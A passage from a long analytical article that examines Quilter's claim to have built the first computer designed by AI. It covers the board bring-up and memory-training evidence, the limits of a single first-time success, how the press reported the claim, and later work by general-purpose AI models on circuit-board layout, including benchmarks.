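The computer powered up without smoke, a short circuit or a collapse in any supply voltage. The power nets were therefore not touching ground, and the supplies came on in an order the processor could accept. This was a weak test of the power copper's resistance, because a processor that has barely started draws much less current than a busy one.

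If a processor of this kind has nothing to start from, a small permanent program inside it waits for instructions over USB. This **USB download mode** requires working power supplies, a clock, a reset signal and the USB data lines. It doesn't require the external memory, so a board can reach this mode even if its memory layout doesn't work.

The engineers used NXP's loading tool to write a complete copy of Linux to the flash storage over USB 2.0, with no disconnections or retries. The tool normally first loads a small program that sets up the main memory, so the memory had probably already passed its first test. A bit on a USB 2.0 line lasts about 2 nanoseconds, six times as long as one on the memory lines, so USB is easier to lay out.

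**U-Boot.** The computer next started from its own storage. U-Boot, the program that prepares the machine and then starts Linux, found the flash chips and started the memory at its full speed of 3,000 million transfers a second. The builders of Novena, a laptop designed by people, also reached U-Boot on their first attempt. In *From Chips to a Laptop*, they take this as a sign that much already worked, including the clocks and voltages.

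Linux started without warnings and accepted a login. It then expanded its file system to fill the 32 GB of storage without errors, a modest test of the lines between the processor and the flash chip.

### Why memory training is demanding but can hide problems

Each bit on a memory line lasts 333 picoseconds, and the voltage is steady enough to read for only part of that time. The best moment to read differs between lines and between individual boards, so the memory controller finds it by experiment, a process called training. The controller sends known patterns, shifts the moment of reading in small steps, and records which settings return the patterns correctly. It then chooses a setting near the middle of the working range. It uses a similar method to adjust the voltage that separates a 0 from a 1.

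Training is demanding because all 32 data lines and the lines that carry addresses and commands need a usable range in the same session. One broken connection or severe reflection usually makes it fail. Quilter says training succeeded immediately, without falling back to a lower speed, which is strong evidence against a gross error in the memory layout.

However, training is also meant to make imperfect boards work. Quilter hasn't published the width of the working range for its module, but suppose it is 160 picoseconds on a good board, and that reflections and crosstalk have narrowed it to 40 on a poor one. The controller reads in the middle of the range on both, so both computers start, but the good board has 80 picoseconds to spare on each side and the poor one has only 20. If the processor then heats up and the range moves by 30 picoseconds before the next training, the good board keeps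 working while the poor one starts to misread bits.

Training can also remove much of a fixed timing error, such as the 18 picoseconds of via delay that the engineers spent a long time correcting. The successful boot therefore doesn't show how accurate their final length matching was. Quilter acknowledges that the controller can compensate for small imperfections, but not for fundamentally wrong routing.

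Engineers can measure the margin directly, for example with an eye diagram, which overlays the voltage traces of many successive bits. The open area in the middle shows the times and voltages at which the receiver can read safely. Altium's *DDR5 PCB Layout, Routing, and Signal Integrity Guidelines* explains that the diagram also reveals timing jitter and interference between successive bits. Quilter lists this kind of margin test as future work.

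A fault can easily stay hidden until someone looks for it. On the podcast Oxide and Friends, engineers at the server maker Oxide describe an impedance mismatch on one of their new boards that made communication unreliable when a connection ran at full bandwidth.

Quilter built its published firmware for NXP's standard evaluation kit and changed only the logo and the model name in U-Boot. The memory therefore seems to have trained with settings that NXP had prepared for its own layout. This suggests that the two modules behave similarly, but Quilter also avoided another source of failure, because the designer of a new board may have to work out these settings.

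### Tests under load

Quilter's engineers then ran the computer with many parts active at once. It took in camera video, stored it in memory, drove a 1080p display, maintained a gigabit Ethernet connection, and responded to a user on the desktop. Quilter reports no resets, no slowing from heat and no stalled connections. The engineers also ran NXP's machine-learning and graphics demonstrations, copied files in both directions over Ethernet, and recorded sound.

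Testing the processor, graphics and memory together is more informative than testing each separately. When all three suddenly draw current at once, supply voltages dip, which can narrow the working range on the memory lines. A board that passes each test alone may therefore crash when the tests run together.

In April 2026, Quilter added a web browser, video calls and two games, and argued that none of this would work if the layout had signal or power problems. That is true of large problems, but small ones can go unnoticed in desktop use. The 32-bit memory connection carries up to 96 billion bits a second. At a tenth of that speed, it carries about 35 trillion bits an hour, so an error rate of one bit in a trillion would produce about 35 errors an hour. Some might crash a program, but many would only change the color of a pixel in a video frame for a fraction of a second. Quilter hasn't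 reported a memory stress test, which would write known data, read it back and count every difference.

Some of the claims also go beyond what was tested. Quilter wrote in November 2025 that every major interface had behaved exactly as designed, but in December it said it had not yet tested PCI Express. The baseboard has an M.2 slot for PCI Express cards, and the processor can run the link at 5 billion transfers a second, faster per line than the memory. According to the April article, the computer streams audio over Bluetooth, but Quilter had left out the Bluetooth module. The engineers may have used a USB adapter, or the article may describe what the software can do on NXP's kit.

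Quilter's December list of remaining work was fairly candid, and the August 2026 article filled in two of its six items:

| Not done by December 2025 | Reported by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| PCI Express connection and speed | Impedance within tolerance, but no test of the link |
| Extended heat and power measurements | Nothing |
| Electromagnetic emissions and immunity | Nothing |
| Margins of the fast signals | Nothing |
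| Long-term reliability | One computer ran Linux for three months without a restart |
| Variation across a larger batch | Ten modules and ten baseboards, and every pair ran |

Three months without a restart makes frequent memory errors unlikely, at least on that unit. But the computer was on Jordan's desk, where the temperature hardly changes, and Quilter doesn't say how busy it was. A car's entertainment system, one of the uses for this processor, has to start in winter and keep working in a hot dashboard.

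All these results come from Quilter. Mitra confirms that the computer powered up on the first build, but Sierra made the boards and has an interest in the project's success. Quilter has released the design files, so an outside laboratory could order its own copies of the boards, but none seems to have published measurements.

### How much one success says about a success rate

The computer started at the first attempt. VentureBeat cites research by Quilter that only about 10 percent of first board versions work, but that figure is for a harder task, and one success is little evidence of a success rate.

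Suppose that layouts produced in this way work the first time with probability $p$. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. A standard way to find the lowest plausible value of $p$ is to ask which value would produce such a run only 5 percent of the time:

$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the computer counts as one attempt, the lower bound on the method's success rate is 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A method with that rate would still succeed in one attempt out of 20, so this result can't rule out a rate of 10 percent. If the two boards count as separate attempts, the bound rises to about 22 percent, but they weren't fully independent because the same engineers prepared and corrected both and the same company built them. It would take 5 successes in a row to raise the bound above 50 percent, and 29 to raise it above 90 percent.

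The ten working pairs do not help with this, because they are copies of one design. They do help estimate how reliably Sierra can reproduce the boards. Ten successes out of ten give a lower bound of 74 percent on the success rate.

The 10 percent figure is also hard to interpret because VentureBeat doesn't explain how Quilter arrived at it or what counts as working. A company that revises its first version to pass an emissions test may count that version as a failure, and Quilter hasn't reported an emissions test of its computer.

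New boards fail for many reasons besides layout. In the same Oxide episode, the engineers also describe wrong clock settings and trouble with pull-down resistors, which hold a signal low when nothing else drives it. A new layout can't cause wrong clock settings, and pull-down trouble is often a mistake in the schematic. Quilter had ruled out most such errors by copying a working circuit and building it once beforehand.

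A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an ordinary first version works only if the layout is right and everything else is right too, that the two are independent, and that together they have a 10 percent chance. If everything else is already known to be right, the chance of success is just the chance that the layout is right:

| Main cause of ordinary failures | Chance that the layout is right | Chance that both boards work |
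|---|---|---|
| Layout only | 10% | 1% |
| Layout and other errors equally | 32% | 10% |
| Mostly other errors | 80% | 64% |

Two working boards would be a striking result if the first row is closest to the truth, but if the last row is, most competent designers could expect the same when redrawing a proven circuit. There is no good public data on which row is closest. Novena's engineers wrote that a first boot like theirs "almost never happens in the real world", which supports the view that success is rare. Their board was a new design, and they had prepared by running their software on the chip maker's kit.

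Quilter could also choose what to announce. If the module had failed, the company could have corrected the design, ordered another module and published later, or published nothing, so readers are more likely to hear about a success than a failure, even if failures are common.

Whatever the rate is, it belongs to the whole process of software, cleanup and manufacturer's review, since the software's unedited layouts were incomplete.

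## The announcement of December 2025 and the dispute over "designed by AI"

Quilter first described the computer publicly on November 7, 2025, in a post on its website. Nesterenko wrote that the company had decided to "directly re-create" NXP's reference design and that "we were just re-doing an existing design". The company called the work Project 27 at the time, and Nesterenko did not claim in the post that the computer was the first of its kind.

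Less than five weeks later, Quilter issued a press release headlined "Quilter Unveils World's First Computer Designed by AI". The text makes a narrower claim, that a single engineer "completed the layout", but it mentions NXP only as the maker of the processor. Most companies that design computers buy the processor from another company, so a reader could easily assume that Quilter had designed everything around it. Quilter's article on preparing the boards, published the day before, had explained that the schematic was also NXP's.

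### How the press described it

VentureBeat interviewed Nesterenko and Tony Fadell, who led development of the iPod at Apple and later founded Nest. The article opens by saying that an AI system "designed a fully functional Linux computer in one week", but then explains that layout is the second of three steps and names NXP's reference platform. Fadell also predicted that the technology would eventually extend to schematics, which implies that it hadn't drawn this one.

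Later reports omitted most of this detail. Mark Tyson's report for Tom's Hardware drew on VentureBeat's interview, but a copy of it, 3DTested's *AI-designed Linux computer with 843 components boots on first attempt*, mentions neither NXP nor a schematic. Slashdot readers were discussing the report by December 16, and Fudzilla's *AI designs a Linux box in a week* (2025) followed on December 17. TechRadar, which cites Tom's Hardware, called the computer "built entirely with AI assistance" and wrote that the AI had handled the cleanup, which engineers did by hand. Tech Edition's *AI designs a Linux computer with 843 parts in a single week* described the machine as "conceived, designed, and assembled in just one week", although NXP had conceived it by 2019.

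SlashGear was more careful than most. It explains that a human engineer defined the schematic and selected all the components before the software ran, and that the AI "didn't invent this from scratch". But it still calls the machine the first computer designed by AI, and it mentions NXP only as the maker of the processor, which gives the impression that the engineer worked for Quilter.

Trade publications varied too. PCD&F reprinted much of the press release but changed the headline to describe Quilter's tool as one that "lays out" a computer design, and attributed the claim with "company says." Electronics Lab credited an engineer using Quilter's AI. Nijhawan, writing for All About Circuits on January 14, 2026, used the headline "For the First Time, AI Designs a Computer" and attributed the claim to Quilter only in a picture caption. In the article, Nijhawan accurately describes the work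 as going from schematic to layout, but also writes that the software grouped the parts and did the fanout automatically, although engineers had done the grouping and some of the fanout.

Some readers were confused as a result. In the comments under Tyson's report, Conor Stewart couldn't tell whether the AI had also drawn the schematic. Another reader, bit_user, thought the two-board design "could be highly significant" because an existing layout program might not be able to divide a circuit between boards, but NXP, not the AI, had divided the circuit.

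### What designing a computer includes

On Hacker News, in the thread that whynotmaybe started, a commenter called nancyminusone asked what the software had been given, and suggested three possibilities:

1. the schematic of a reference design, with every part specified;
2. a block diagram of the main components, with a free choice of the remaining parts;
3. a plain request for a Linux board.

The commenter correctly guessed the first. Another commenter, thomascountz, then quoted Quilter's article on preparing the boards and concluded that the software "did not 'design' the computer".

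The argument is that designing a computer includes choosing its architecture, selecting its parts and drawing its circuit, all of which NXP had done. On this view, Quilter's software designed only the layout, which is one part of a computer's design.

Nobody disputes what NXP did, so the argument depends on what people mean by "designing a computer".

One answer to this objection is that it sets the standard too high, because few people have ever designed a computer without copying a circuit. When a Slashdot commenter accused the project of stealing other people's work, another replied that this is how electrical engineering works, since chip makers publish reference circuits for engineers to copy. This is a fair point about originality, but an engineer who borrows circuits from five datasheets still has to choose them, make them work together and decide what the product is for, and Quilter's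 project involved almost none of that work.

Quilter has a better defense in how the trade uses the word "design". People who lay out boards are called PCB designers, and Fadell's statement in the press release that the best boards are "still designed by humans, track by track" is plainly about layout. In that sense, "the first computer with AI-designed boards" would have been a reasonable claim, apart from the question of how much people contributed to the layout. But this usage applies to boards, not to whole computers. If a human specialist had redrawn NXP's two boards from NXP's schematic, hardly anyone would say they had designed a computer.

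Quilter's favorite comparison, to compilers, also supports the critics. Nesterenko called the project "the compiler moment for hardware", and Fadell told VentureBeat that engineers once distrusted compilers in the same way. A compiler translates a program that somebody has written into instructions the processor can run. People used to do this skilled work by hand, and compilers do it very well, but nobody credits a compiler with writing the program.

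Quilter's defenders also point out that layout is difficult. According to VentureBeat, it takes four to eight weeks for a moderately complex board and three months or more for a sophisticated one. Keeping the schematic fixed also made the experiment cleaner, and one Hacker News commenter called it a "pretty reasonable place to start". Both points are good reasons to run the test and take the result seriously, but they don't justify the headline, because an experiment that holds the circuit constant can't show that software can design one.

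Holding the schematic constant also removed some of the difficulty of ordinary design work. A Slashdot commenter who appears to be an engineer says schematic and layout normally change together. Engineers start both before they know everything about the product, and a late discovery can set off an "avalanche" of changes. Someone had already worked through this process for NXP's boards. The commenter thought an AI that could handle the high-level design as well as the schematic and layout would be a "game-changer".

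Another objection is to the word "by". A Hacker News commenter wrote that the computer was "designed with AI, not by AI", and a Slashdot commenter compared it to a letter that a language model drafts and a person then heavily edits. The accuracy of that comparison depends on how much of the layout survived the cleanup, which is still disputed. But "with" is clearly the safer word, and Quilter itself described the project as a snapshot of "AI-assisted PCB design" on December 28, 2025.

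### Whether it was the first

Several earlier projects could also claim to be the first computer designed by AI, depending on how one defines the terms.

Processors are the most obvious rivals to Quilter's computer. In 2023, researchers at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, designed a small eight-bit processor in conversation with an AI model, in a project called Chip Chat. The model wrote the processor's logic in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. In the same year, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used a program to generate the logic of a larger processor from examples of inputs and outputs, and the finished chip ran Linux. In both cases software worked out a circuit, which Quilter's software did not do. But a processor also needs memory, a power supply and a board to make a computer, and people supplied those.

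Quilter's own earlier boards are another problem for the claim. Besides the Arduino Uno of 2023, Quilter's project blog lists a variant of the Raspberry Pi Pico and a board that recognizes faces in real time. Each is built around a microcontroller, a chip that combines a processor with memory and runs whatever program the user loads. These boards are computers in a broad sense, although few people would call an Arduino one.

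Dion's 1987 autorouter came from a computer maker, so it's quite possible that a program routed the boards of a working computer decades before Quilter existed. People would have placed the parts on those boards, as they did on Quilter's module.

| Case | Result | What the software decided | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorouted boards, 1980s | Possibly whole computers | Routing | Circuit, parts and placement |
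| Chip Chat, 2023 | A processor | Logic, guided by an engineer | The task, and everything outside the chip |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2023 | A processor that ran Linux | Logic | Instruction set, and everything outside the chip |
| Quilter's Arduino Uno, 2023 | A microcontroller board | Layout | Circuit and parts |
| Quilter's NXP computer, 2025 | A whole Linux computer | Most of the routing and about 60 percent of the placement | Circuit, parts and the rest of the layout |

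Quilter's claim therefore holds only if "computer" excludes microcontroller boards, since the Arduino copy came first, and "designed" excludes the circuit, since the 2025 machine wouldn't otherwise qualify. The definition of "AI" must also include Quilter's software but exclude older autorouters, which is hard to check because Quilter hasn't published how much of the routing its neural networks do.

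With all three definitions in place, the claim may well be true, since no earlier Linux computer seems to have had its boards laid out mostly by a learning program. A machine that meets the fuller sense of "designed" came later, if at all. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had designed three electronic devices from start to finish, and that their circuitry needed no fixes.

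Quilter later changed the title of its project page to call the machine the "First Computer Designed by Physics-Driven AI". This makes "first" easier to defend, because "physics-driven AI" is Quilter's own description of its product, but it doesn't change the meaning of "designed". A heading further down the page, "Automation Does the Layout", is more accurate. A banner on Quilter's website still used the older wording in the autumn of 2026.

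### Who supplied the evidence

As SlashGear noted, all the data on the computer's development, testing and performance came from Quilter. The company also has a direct commercial interest in the comparison with manual work. Nesterenko told VentureBeat that Quilter charges roughly what a human specialist would for the same number of pins, and that customers choose it because it is ten times faster. The 428-hour estimate supports that sales argument.

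Fadell, the best-known person to endorse the project, invests in Quilter and advises the company. He helped to shape the product, sending Nesterenko emails with up to a dozen pages of detailed comments. He first disclosed his investment and advisory role with the announcement, and told VentureBeat that he had waited until there was "something you could hang your hat on". Fadell has used the software and asked his own startups to use it, so his endorsement is better informed than most investors' statements, but he didn't report how those startups' boards turned out.

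The design files are the main reason not to dismiss the evidence as marketing. They include both Quilter's unedited output and its corrected boards, so an outsider can check whether the circuit matches NXP's, how complete the software's layout was and which traces the engineers changed. The Hacker News commenter rasz made some of these checks and published a damaging critique of the copper, which would have been impossible from photographs alone.

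The files don't show how long anyone worked, where the quotes for manual layout came from, or how many runs Quilter discarded. Stewart raised the last point in a comment on Tyson's report, writing that the successful attempt might have been the thousandth. Another reader replied that these were the first boards Quilter had actually built. Both may be partly right, because the module went through many nightly software runs before Quilter built it.

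Stewart also wanted a few experts with no connection to Quilter to review the design. A year later, nobody seems to have published such a review.

### Reception during 2026

Bild wrote in Hackster that it was too early to say whether the project was the start of a big change, and warned that things might look worse "once more light is shined on the matter". Nijhawan was more positive about the demonstration but doubted that it showed much about faster boards, where small layout decisions matter more and engineers still have to review the result closely.

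Coverage in the trade magazine I-Connect007 was friendlier. *When Layout Learns* (LaRont, 2026), an interview with Ben Jordan of Quilter published on March 24, acknowledges that automated layout has "a reputation designers would rather forget" before turning to Jordan's work. LaRont also compares layout to the mundane tasks that AI agents can take over. Many board designers would probably object to that comparison. VentureBeat mentions T-shirts on which engineers vow to "never trust the auto-router".

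In May 2026, Max Maxfield covered the computer in EE Journal under the headline "AI-Powered PCB Layout Tool Delivers a Working SBC" (single-board computer). He wrote that it "boots, runs a browser, and behaves exactly as a single-board computer should", according to *AI Autonomously Designs a Working Computer*, an article by AtlasPCBEngineering on a board manufacturer's blog. Maxfield's headline called the product a layout tool, but the blog article's title again presented it as an AI that designs computers. The article's list of tasks is more careful, and assigns the architecture, component choice and schematic to people. However, it also credits the AI with placing the parts of the memory interface, which on this computer were in NXP's original positions.

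AtlasPCBEngineering also says that laying out a single-board computer manually takes two to four weeks, or 80 to 160 hours for one person working full time. By that estimate, Quilter's 38.5 hours of cleanup would cut the work by a factor of two to four instead of eleven. The estimate is general and probably covers simpler boards too, but the company was promoting Quilter's result and had no obvious reason to understate the saving.

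The most prominent specialist to support Quilter in 2026 was Eric Bogatin, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder who wrote a standard textbook on signal integrity (how well signals keep their shape as they travel to the receiver). Quilter (2026) announced on September 9 that Bogatin had become its first Technical Fellow, and quoted him praising a platform that works from physics "rather than relying on heuristics". This is hard to reconcile with Quilter's own help page, which describes most of the software's checks as geometric and based on designers' habits. Bogatin's statement is about the company's general approach and doesn't mention the NXP computer.

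Customers have said very little in public. Nesterenko told VentureBeat that an executive from a major customer picked up the boards during a meeting and photographed them from every angle, but he didn't name the company. Quilter's home page, *Physics-Driven AI That Automates PCB Layout*, lists Amazon's cloud division, Nvidia and Siemens as "trusted industry partners". Quilter's software runs on Amazon's cloud, uses Nvidia's processors and reads files from Siemens's layout program, so these companies may be partners without ever having used Quilter to lay out a board. No customer seems to have published a record of how long its own boards took with and without Quilter, including the ones that failed, which would be a more useful endorsement.

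## General-purpose AI models that lay out circuit boards, September to December 2026

When Nesterenko explained in December 2025 why Quilter had built a specialized program, he argued that a program that copies people's boards can't become better than those people. The argument also counts against general-purpose language models, which start by learning to predict text and code that people have published. Less than a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic had both shown devices whose circuits and boards their models had designed. Quilter's doubts about language models now look mostly wrong for simple boards, but they still have some support for dense boards with fast memory, mainly from a trial that Quilter ran itself.

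### Astra in KiCad

At the start of September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that can operate ordinary computer programs. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes launch videos in which the model formatted legal documents, used a government website and built 3D models. Another video showed it laying out a circuit board in KiCad, a free layout program. According to Quilter, the 15-second clip condenses a run of 2 minutes 54 seconds. Astra started from a finished schematic, then placed and connected the parts. OpenAI called the result a "manufacturable PCB".

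Quilter called this the strongest result any lab had shown for a model operating electronics software, but noted that "manufacturable" means only that a factory can make the board. OpenAI published no measurements of a finished board, so the video doesn't show whether this one would work. That may not matter much for a slow, simple board, because almost any layout that follows the design rules will work. For a computer with fast memory, most of the difficulty is designing a board that works once it's made.

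Other people then tested Astra publicly in KiCad. Quilter compared these tests and found that in those that produced a routed board, Astra had passed the routing to Freerouting, a conventional autorouter. The copper in those tests could therefore be no better than Freerouting could make it. In LG's CADET experiments, Freerouting routed about two thirds of small two-layer boards without faults.

This makes the tests less impressive as evidence of routing skill, but it may be a sensible way to work. One contributor to the KiCad forum, whom Quilter cites, thinks placement is the hard part and says well-placed boards have autorouted acceptably for thirty years. A model can also use the router to test its placements. Freerouting needed about 46 seconds per board in the LG experiments, so a model could try nearly 80 placements of a small board in an hour and keep the best. But a model that routes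 its first placement once and stops works much like a person using an autorouter in the 1990s.

### Astra on the Speedrun module

Quilter also tried Astra on a much harder board, the eight-layer module of its own computer. This time the model worked in Altium Designer, the program Quilter's engineers had used for the same board. Quilter reports that the "Astra-led workflow" made 98.1 percent of the required connections but failed the acceptance criteria. It left connections open, put traces on ground layers where the rules allowed none, and failed the memory timing checks.

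The table compares this with the run Quilter chose in 2025. The estimates of open connections again assume that the module has roughly 1,550 to 3,100 connections.

| | Quilter's software, 2025 | Astra in Altium, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections made | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Connections left open (estimate) | 20–40 | 29–59 |
| Layout rules | No design rule violations | Traces on forbidden ground layers |
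| Memory timing | Software ignored via delay, engineers redid the matching | Failed the checks |
| Outcome | Worked after 26.5 hours of cleanup | Failed Quilter's criteria |

The gap in completion is only about 9 to 19 connections, but the traces on the ground layers inflate Astra's figure. They use space that a router following the rules wouldn't have, and they interrupt the return path of the fast signals. If an engineer moved them back to the signal layers, some might not fit, and the completion rate would then fall below 98.1 percent.

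The other two failures distinguish the programs less clearly. Quilter's own layout also had open connections, and its memory signals were mismatched because the software had ignored via delay. The software's unedited layout would therefore have failed the same criteria in 2025.

A more useful comparison would be the time an engineer needs to correct each layout. Quilter argues in the same article that a layout tool should not leave an engineer with more cleanup than manual layout would have taken. Its engineers spent 26.5 hours correcting the module that their own software laid out. Correcting Astra's might have taken 30 hours or 150, and the completion rate and list of failures are not enough to tell.

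The comparison also depends on how much help each program received. Quilter's software started from NXP's placement and a partly hand-drawn fanout, and Quilter's engineers had spent months improving the software on this board. It also completed more connections with 2 mil traces than with 3 mil traces. Quilter's summary of the Astra trial doesn't give the trace width or the starting placement. If Astra had to place the parts itself, or used 3 mil traces, its result was better than it looks in the table. But Astra may have been trained on NXP's and Quilter's finished layouts of this board, which are both on the web.

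Quilter sells a competing product, chose the board and set the criteria, so it would be better if somebody else repeated the trial. But Quilter did report the completion rate, which I'd expect a company that only wanted to make Astra look bad to leave out.

### Devices designed from start to finish

In November 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had models design whole products, including the parts of the work that NXP had done for Quilter. OpenAI presented its device on November 3 in *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*. The device lets a user talk to Codex, the company's coding agent. The Chinese news site Ifeng describes the work in *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra chose the electronic parts, laid out the board to fit inside the case, and designed the case and the software. Two employees ran the project on the side and had a design in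 less than a week. A contract manufacturer then made a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

OpenAI wanted to test whether Astra could create a device without anyone editing its work directly. OpenAI says the design still needs several rounds of review and changes before mass production, because Astra didn't always allow for the manufacturer's limits, tolerances and assembly needs. Human engineers make such mistakes too, as Sierra's questions about the files for Quilter's computer showed.

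Anthropic followed on November 9 with prototypes of a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) reports that people gave Claude Fable 5.2 a short request for each device, and the model produced the specifications, schematics, board layouts, firmware and parts lists. Diode Computers, a company that designs and manufactures circuit boards, assembled the devices following the model's directions. Anthropic says the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry. That claim doesn't cover the firmware or the cases.

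When copper was getting crowded around a chip in the speakerphone, Claude moved some signals to different pins. Many chips allow this because several of their pins can do the same job. Suppose two neighboring pins carry signals A and B, and the part opposite has its pins in the order B and A. The two traces have to cross, so one of them needs vias and space on another layer. Swapping the two signals at the chip lets both traces run straight across.

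A swap like this changes the schematic, and the firmware has to use the new pins. Claude was responsible for the schematic, the layout and the firmware, so it could solve a routing problem by changing the circuit. Quilter's software could not do this on the NXP computer because the company had deliberately fixed the schematic.

Three working designs are also slightly better evidence than one. If these were the only devices Claude attempted, the formula used earlier for Quilter's first boot gives a lower bound of 37 percent on Claude's success rate, based on three successes out of three. The three designs test more of the design process too, because Claude had no single reference kit with a proven circuit to copy.

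But the boards were probably much easier to lay out than Quilter's module. EconoTimes mentions USB and Ethernet connections, for which Claude specified the routes and spacing. Both tolerate larger errors in length than the module's memory lines. EconoTimes also notes that the builds don't show whether the devices would be reliable over the long term or pass commercial certification. The evidence for Quilter's computer has similar gaps.

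### A synthesizer module built at home

Users have started to design circuit boards with general-purpose AI models without a company's help. *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2* (Svensson, 2026) describes asking Claude for a modular synthesizer module that plays several notes at once, with a display, a filter and reverb. Claude spent about thirty minutes on the design, including the software and some rendered images. Svensson had made a few simpler boards before and says each took several evenings, partly because the design programs were hard to learn.

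Svensson ordered the parts and measured them. Some dimensions hadn't been documented, so the board needed a small revision. A manufacturer delivered the boards about a week after the order. Svensson soldered the parts by hand, following a guide Claude had written, and loaded the software. The module worked when it was switched on. The whole project cost about $200.

Svensson doesn't consider it an advanced project. The board carries a Daisy Seed3, a ready-made module that handles most of the board's functions, and Claude mainly had to connect it to power, controls and audio sockets. This was roughly like designing a simple baseboard for Quilter's computer and buying the difficult module. The knobs are also so close together that Svensson calls the ergonomics "terrible", a flaw that no electrical check would catch because nothing is wrong with the circuit.

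Quilter mentions another user, a Hackaday commenter, whose three modest AI-designed boards worked the first time. People whose boards fail may be less likely to write about them, so these reports are better evidence that AI can design a working board than of how often it does. Hobbyists can also accept faults that manufacturers can't. Posch (2026) points out in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* that most commercial boards have to handle every edge case and pass strict testing before a production run.

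### What the benchmarks measure

Posch's article also reports that Astra scored 69.3 percent on EEBench, a test of AI agents on electrical engineering tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored about the same, but Astra was cheaper and faster. The first version of EEBench has 13 tasks in analog and digital circuit design and checks the answers by simulation. As Quilter points out, EEBench doesn't test board layout.

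The score combines technical performance $T$, which counts for 65 percent, with cost efficiency $C$, which counts for 35 percent and compares the price of the chosen parts with a reference list. If the two simply add up, the total is:

$$S = 0.65\,T + 0.35\,C$$

A model could then score 69.3 with a perfect technical score and a cost score of only 12, or with a perfect cost score and a technical score of 53. An engineer would much prefer the first. The margin of error is 10 points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little. Atopile, which makes a code-based tool for designing boards with AI agents, built and pays for the benchmark.

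Other scores that companies and reporters cite for electronics measure different skills:

| Test | What the model has to do | Reported scores |
|---|---|---|
| EEBench | Design circuits, checked by simulation | Astra 69.3% |
| PCB Gym | Place parts and route connections | Claude Fable 5.2 69%, Claude Fable 5 25% |
| BenchCAD 2.0 | Rebuild 3D parts and identify connections on boards | Newer internal OpenAI model 0.875, Astra 0.594 |
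| BenchCAD 2.1 | Rebuild 3D parts and assemblies | Claude Fable 5.2 83.5% |

The PCB Gym and BenchCAD 2.1 scores come from EconoTimes, and the BenchCAD 2.0 scores come from 凤凰网. Only PCB Gym tests layout. Claude's score on it rose sharply between two versions of the same model, from 25 to 69 percent, but the test is internal, so Quilter can't run its software on the same boards. The 69 percent score also suggests that Claude still gets a good deal of layout wrong.

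### Quilter's case against language models

Quilter published its case on September 8, within days of Astra's release, and acknowledged that the technology was changing fast. Some of its arguments have held up better than others.

Public boards are scarce and mainly hobby projects, and very few come with a record of what went wrong and how somebody fixed it. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (Pearce, 2026) lists scarce data as a key problem for generative AI in this field. Mistakes are also slow to discover, because a board has to go through a factory first, while a programmer can run faulty code within minutes.

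This is a good argument against learning only from published boards, but AI companies can also generate practice problems and have a computer score the answers, as Quilter does. Anthropic began working with Diode a little over a year before its November results, training Claude on simple tasks such as reading a chip's datasheet to find which other parts the chip needs. At that time, Anthropic's models couldn't reliably lay out a board. Diode's engineers also describe circuits in code, which a language model can work with more easily than a drawing, and software converts the code into a KiCad project.

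Quilter also argues that language models are bad at geometry. It cites GeoGramBench, on which all 19 models tested scored below 50 percent at the hardest level. Newer models seem to have improved. Williams describes a jump in spatial reasoning with Astra, which built a car transmission in a 3D design program and, after five attempts, painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Claude Fable 5.2 nearly doubled its predecessor's score on BenchCAD 2.1. Newer models may still be bad at fitting thousands of traces onto a crowded board, which is a different task from painting or rebuilding a 3D part, but Quilter can no longer infer that from the older tests.

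The argument about search is stronger. Placement and routing depend on each other, and Quilter says that a language model in KiCad does one and then the other, with no way to learn how an early placement affected a trace hundreds of steps later. Claude's speakerphone shows that a model can go back and change earlier decisions when the routing gets crowded. Oddly, Quilter supports its point with a quote from one of its own engineers, Fayaz Rahman, who says of the router, "we can't do some sort of backtracking". A model operating a layout program can backtrack quite easily by deleting some traces and trying again.

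Cost is a bigger problem for the model. Quilter's software produces many candidate layouts at once, whereas a model working through a layout program usually produces one. An AI company could run a thousand sessions in parallel. Quilter says this wouldn't help without a way to judge the physics of the results, which seems too pessimistic because a script can run the rule checks, measure trace lengths and call a commercial solver. The search would still be expensive if the model had to reason about every trace. Giving the routing to a conventional program, as Astra did in the public tests, avoids much of that expense.

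Quilter's last main objection is that nothing in a language model calculates what a circuit will do. A model can explain crosstalk and still draw a board that has it. Quilter accepts that a model could call a field solver or an impedance calculator, just as it runs Python for arithmetic. But the solver would only do the physics. The model would still have to do the search and turn numbers into geometry, which Quilter considers its weakest skills.

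Astra failed on memory timing. A model can write a script that calculates in seconds how much longer each trace has to be, but the hard part is finding room for the extra copper on a crowded board. The result fits Quilter's explanation, although one trial can't show whether Astra failed because it was weak at geometry, lacked tools or stopped too early.

Quilter's software also relies on a solver, so relying on one can't be an objection in itself. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, Quilter's favorite example of a good design, also combines a neural network that suggests steps with a conventional program that checks them. It solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, while the best earlier system solved 10. This result supports pairing a learned program with an exact checker, but it doesn't show that the learned program has to be specialized.

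For now, the evidence favors specialized software mainly on dense, fast boards. A KiCad forum user who works with language models, quoted by Quilter, found them "moderately good at PCB design but still very bad with high frequency signals". Both the Speedrun trial and the successful devices fit that assessment. The two kinds of program could also work together. Quilter already considers language models useful for drafting schematics, choosing parts and reviewing layouts. A model could probably also prepare the floor plan and the list of special nets, which Quilter's engineers made by hand in 2025.

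Quilter may face competition on easier boards first. Most of its customers want boards for test equipment, and many of those are probably closer in difficulty to Svensson's synthesizer than to a computer with fast memory.
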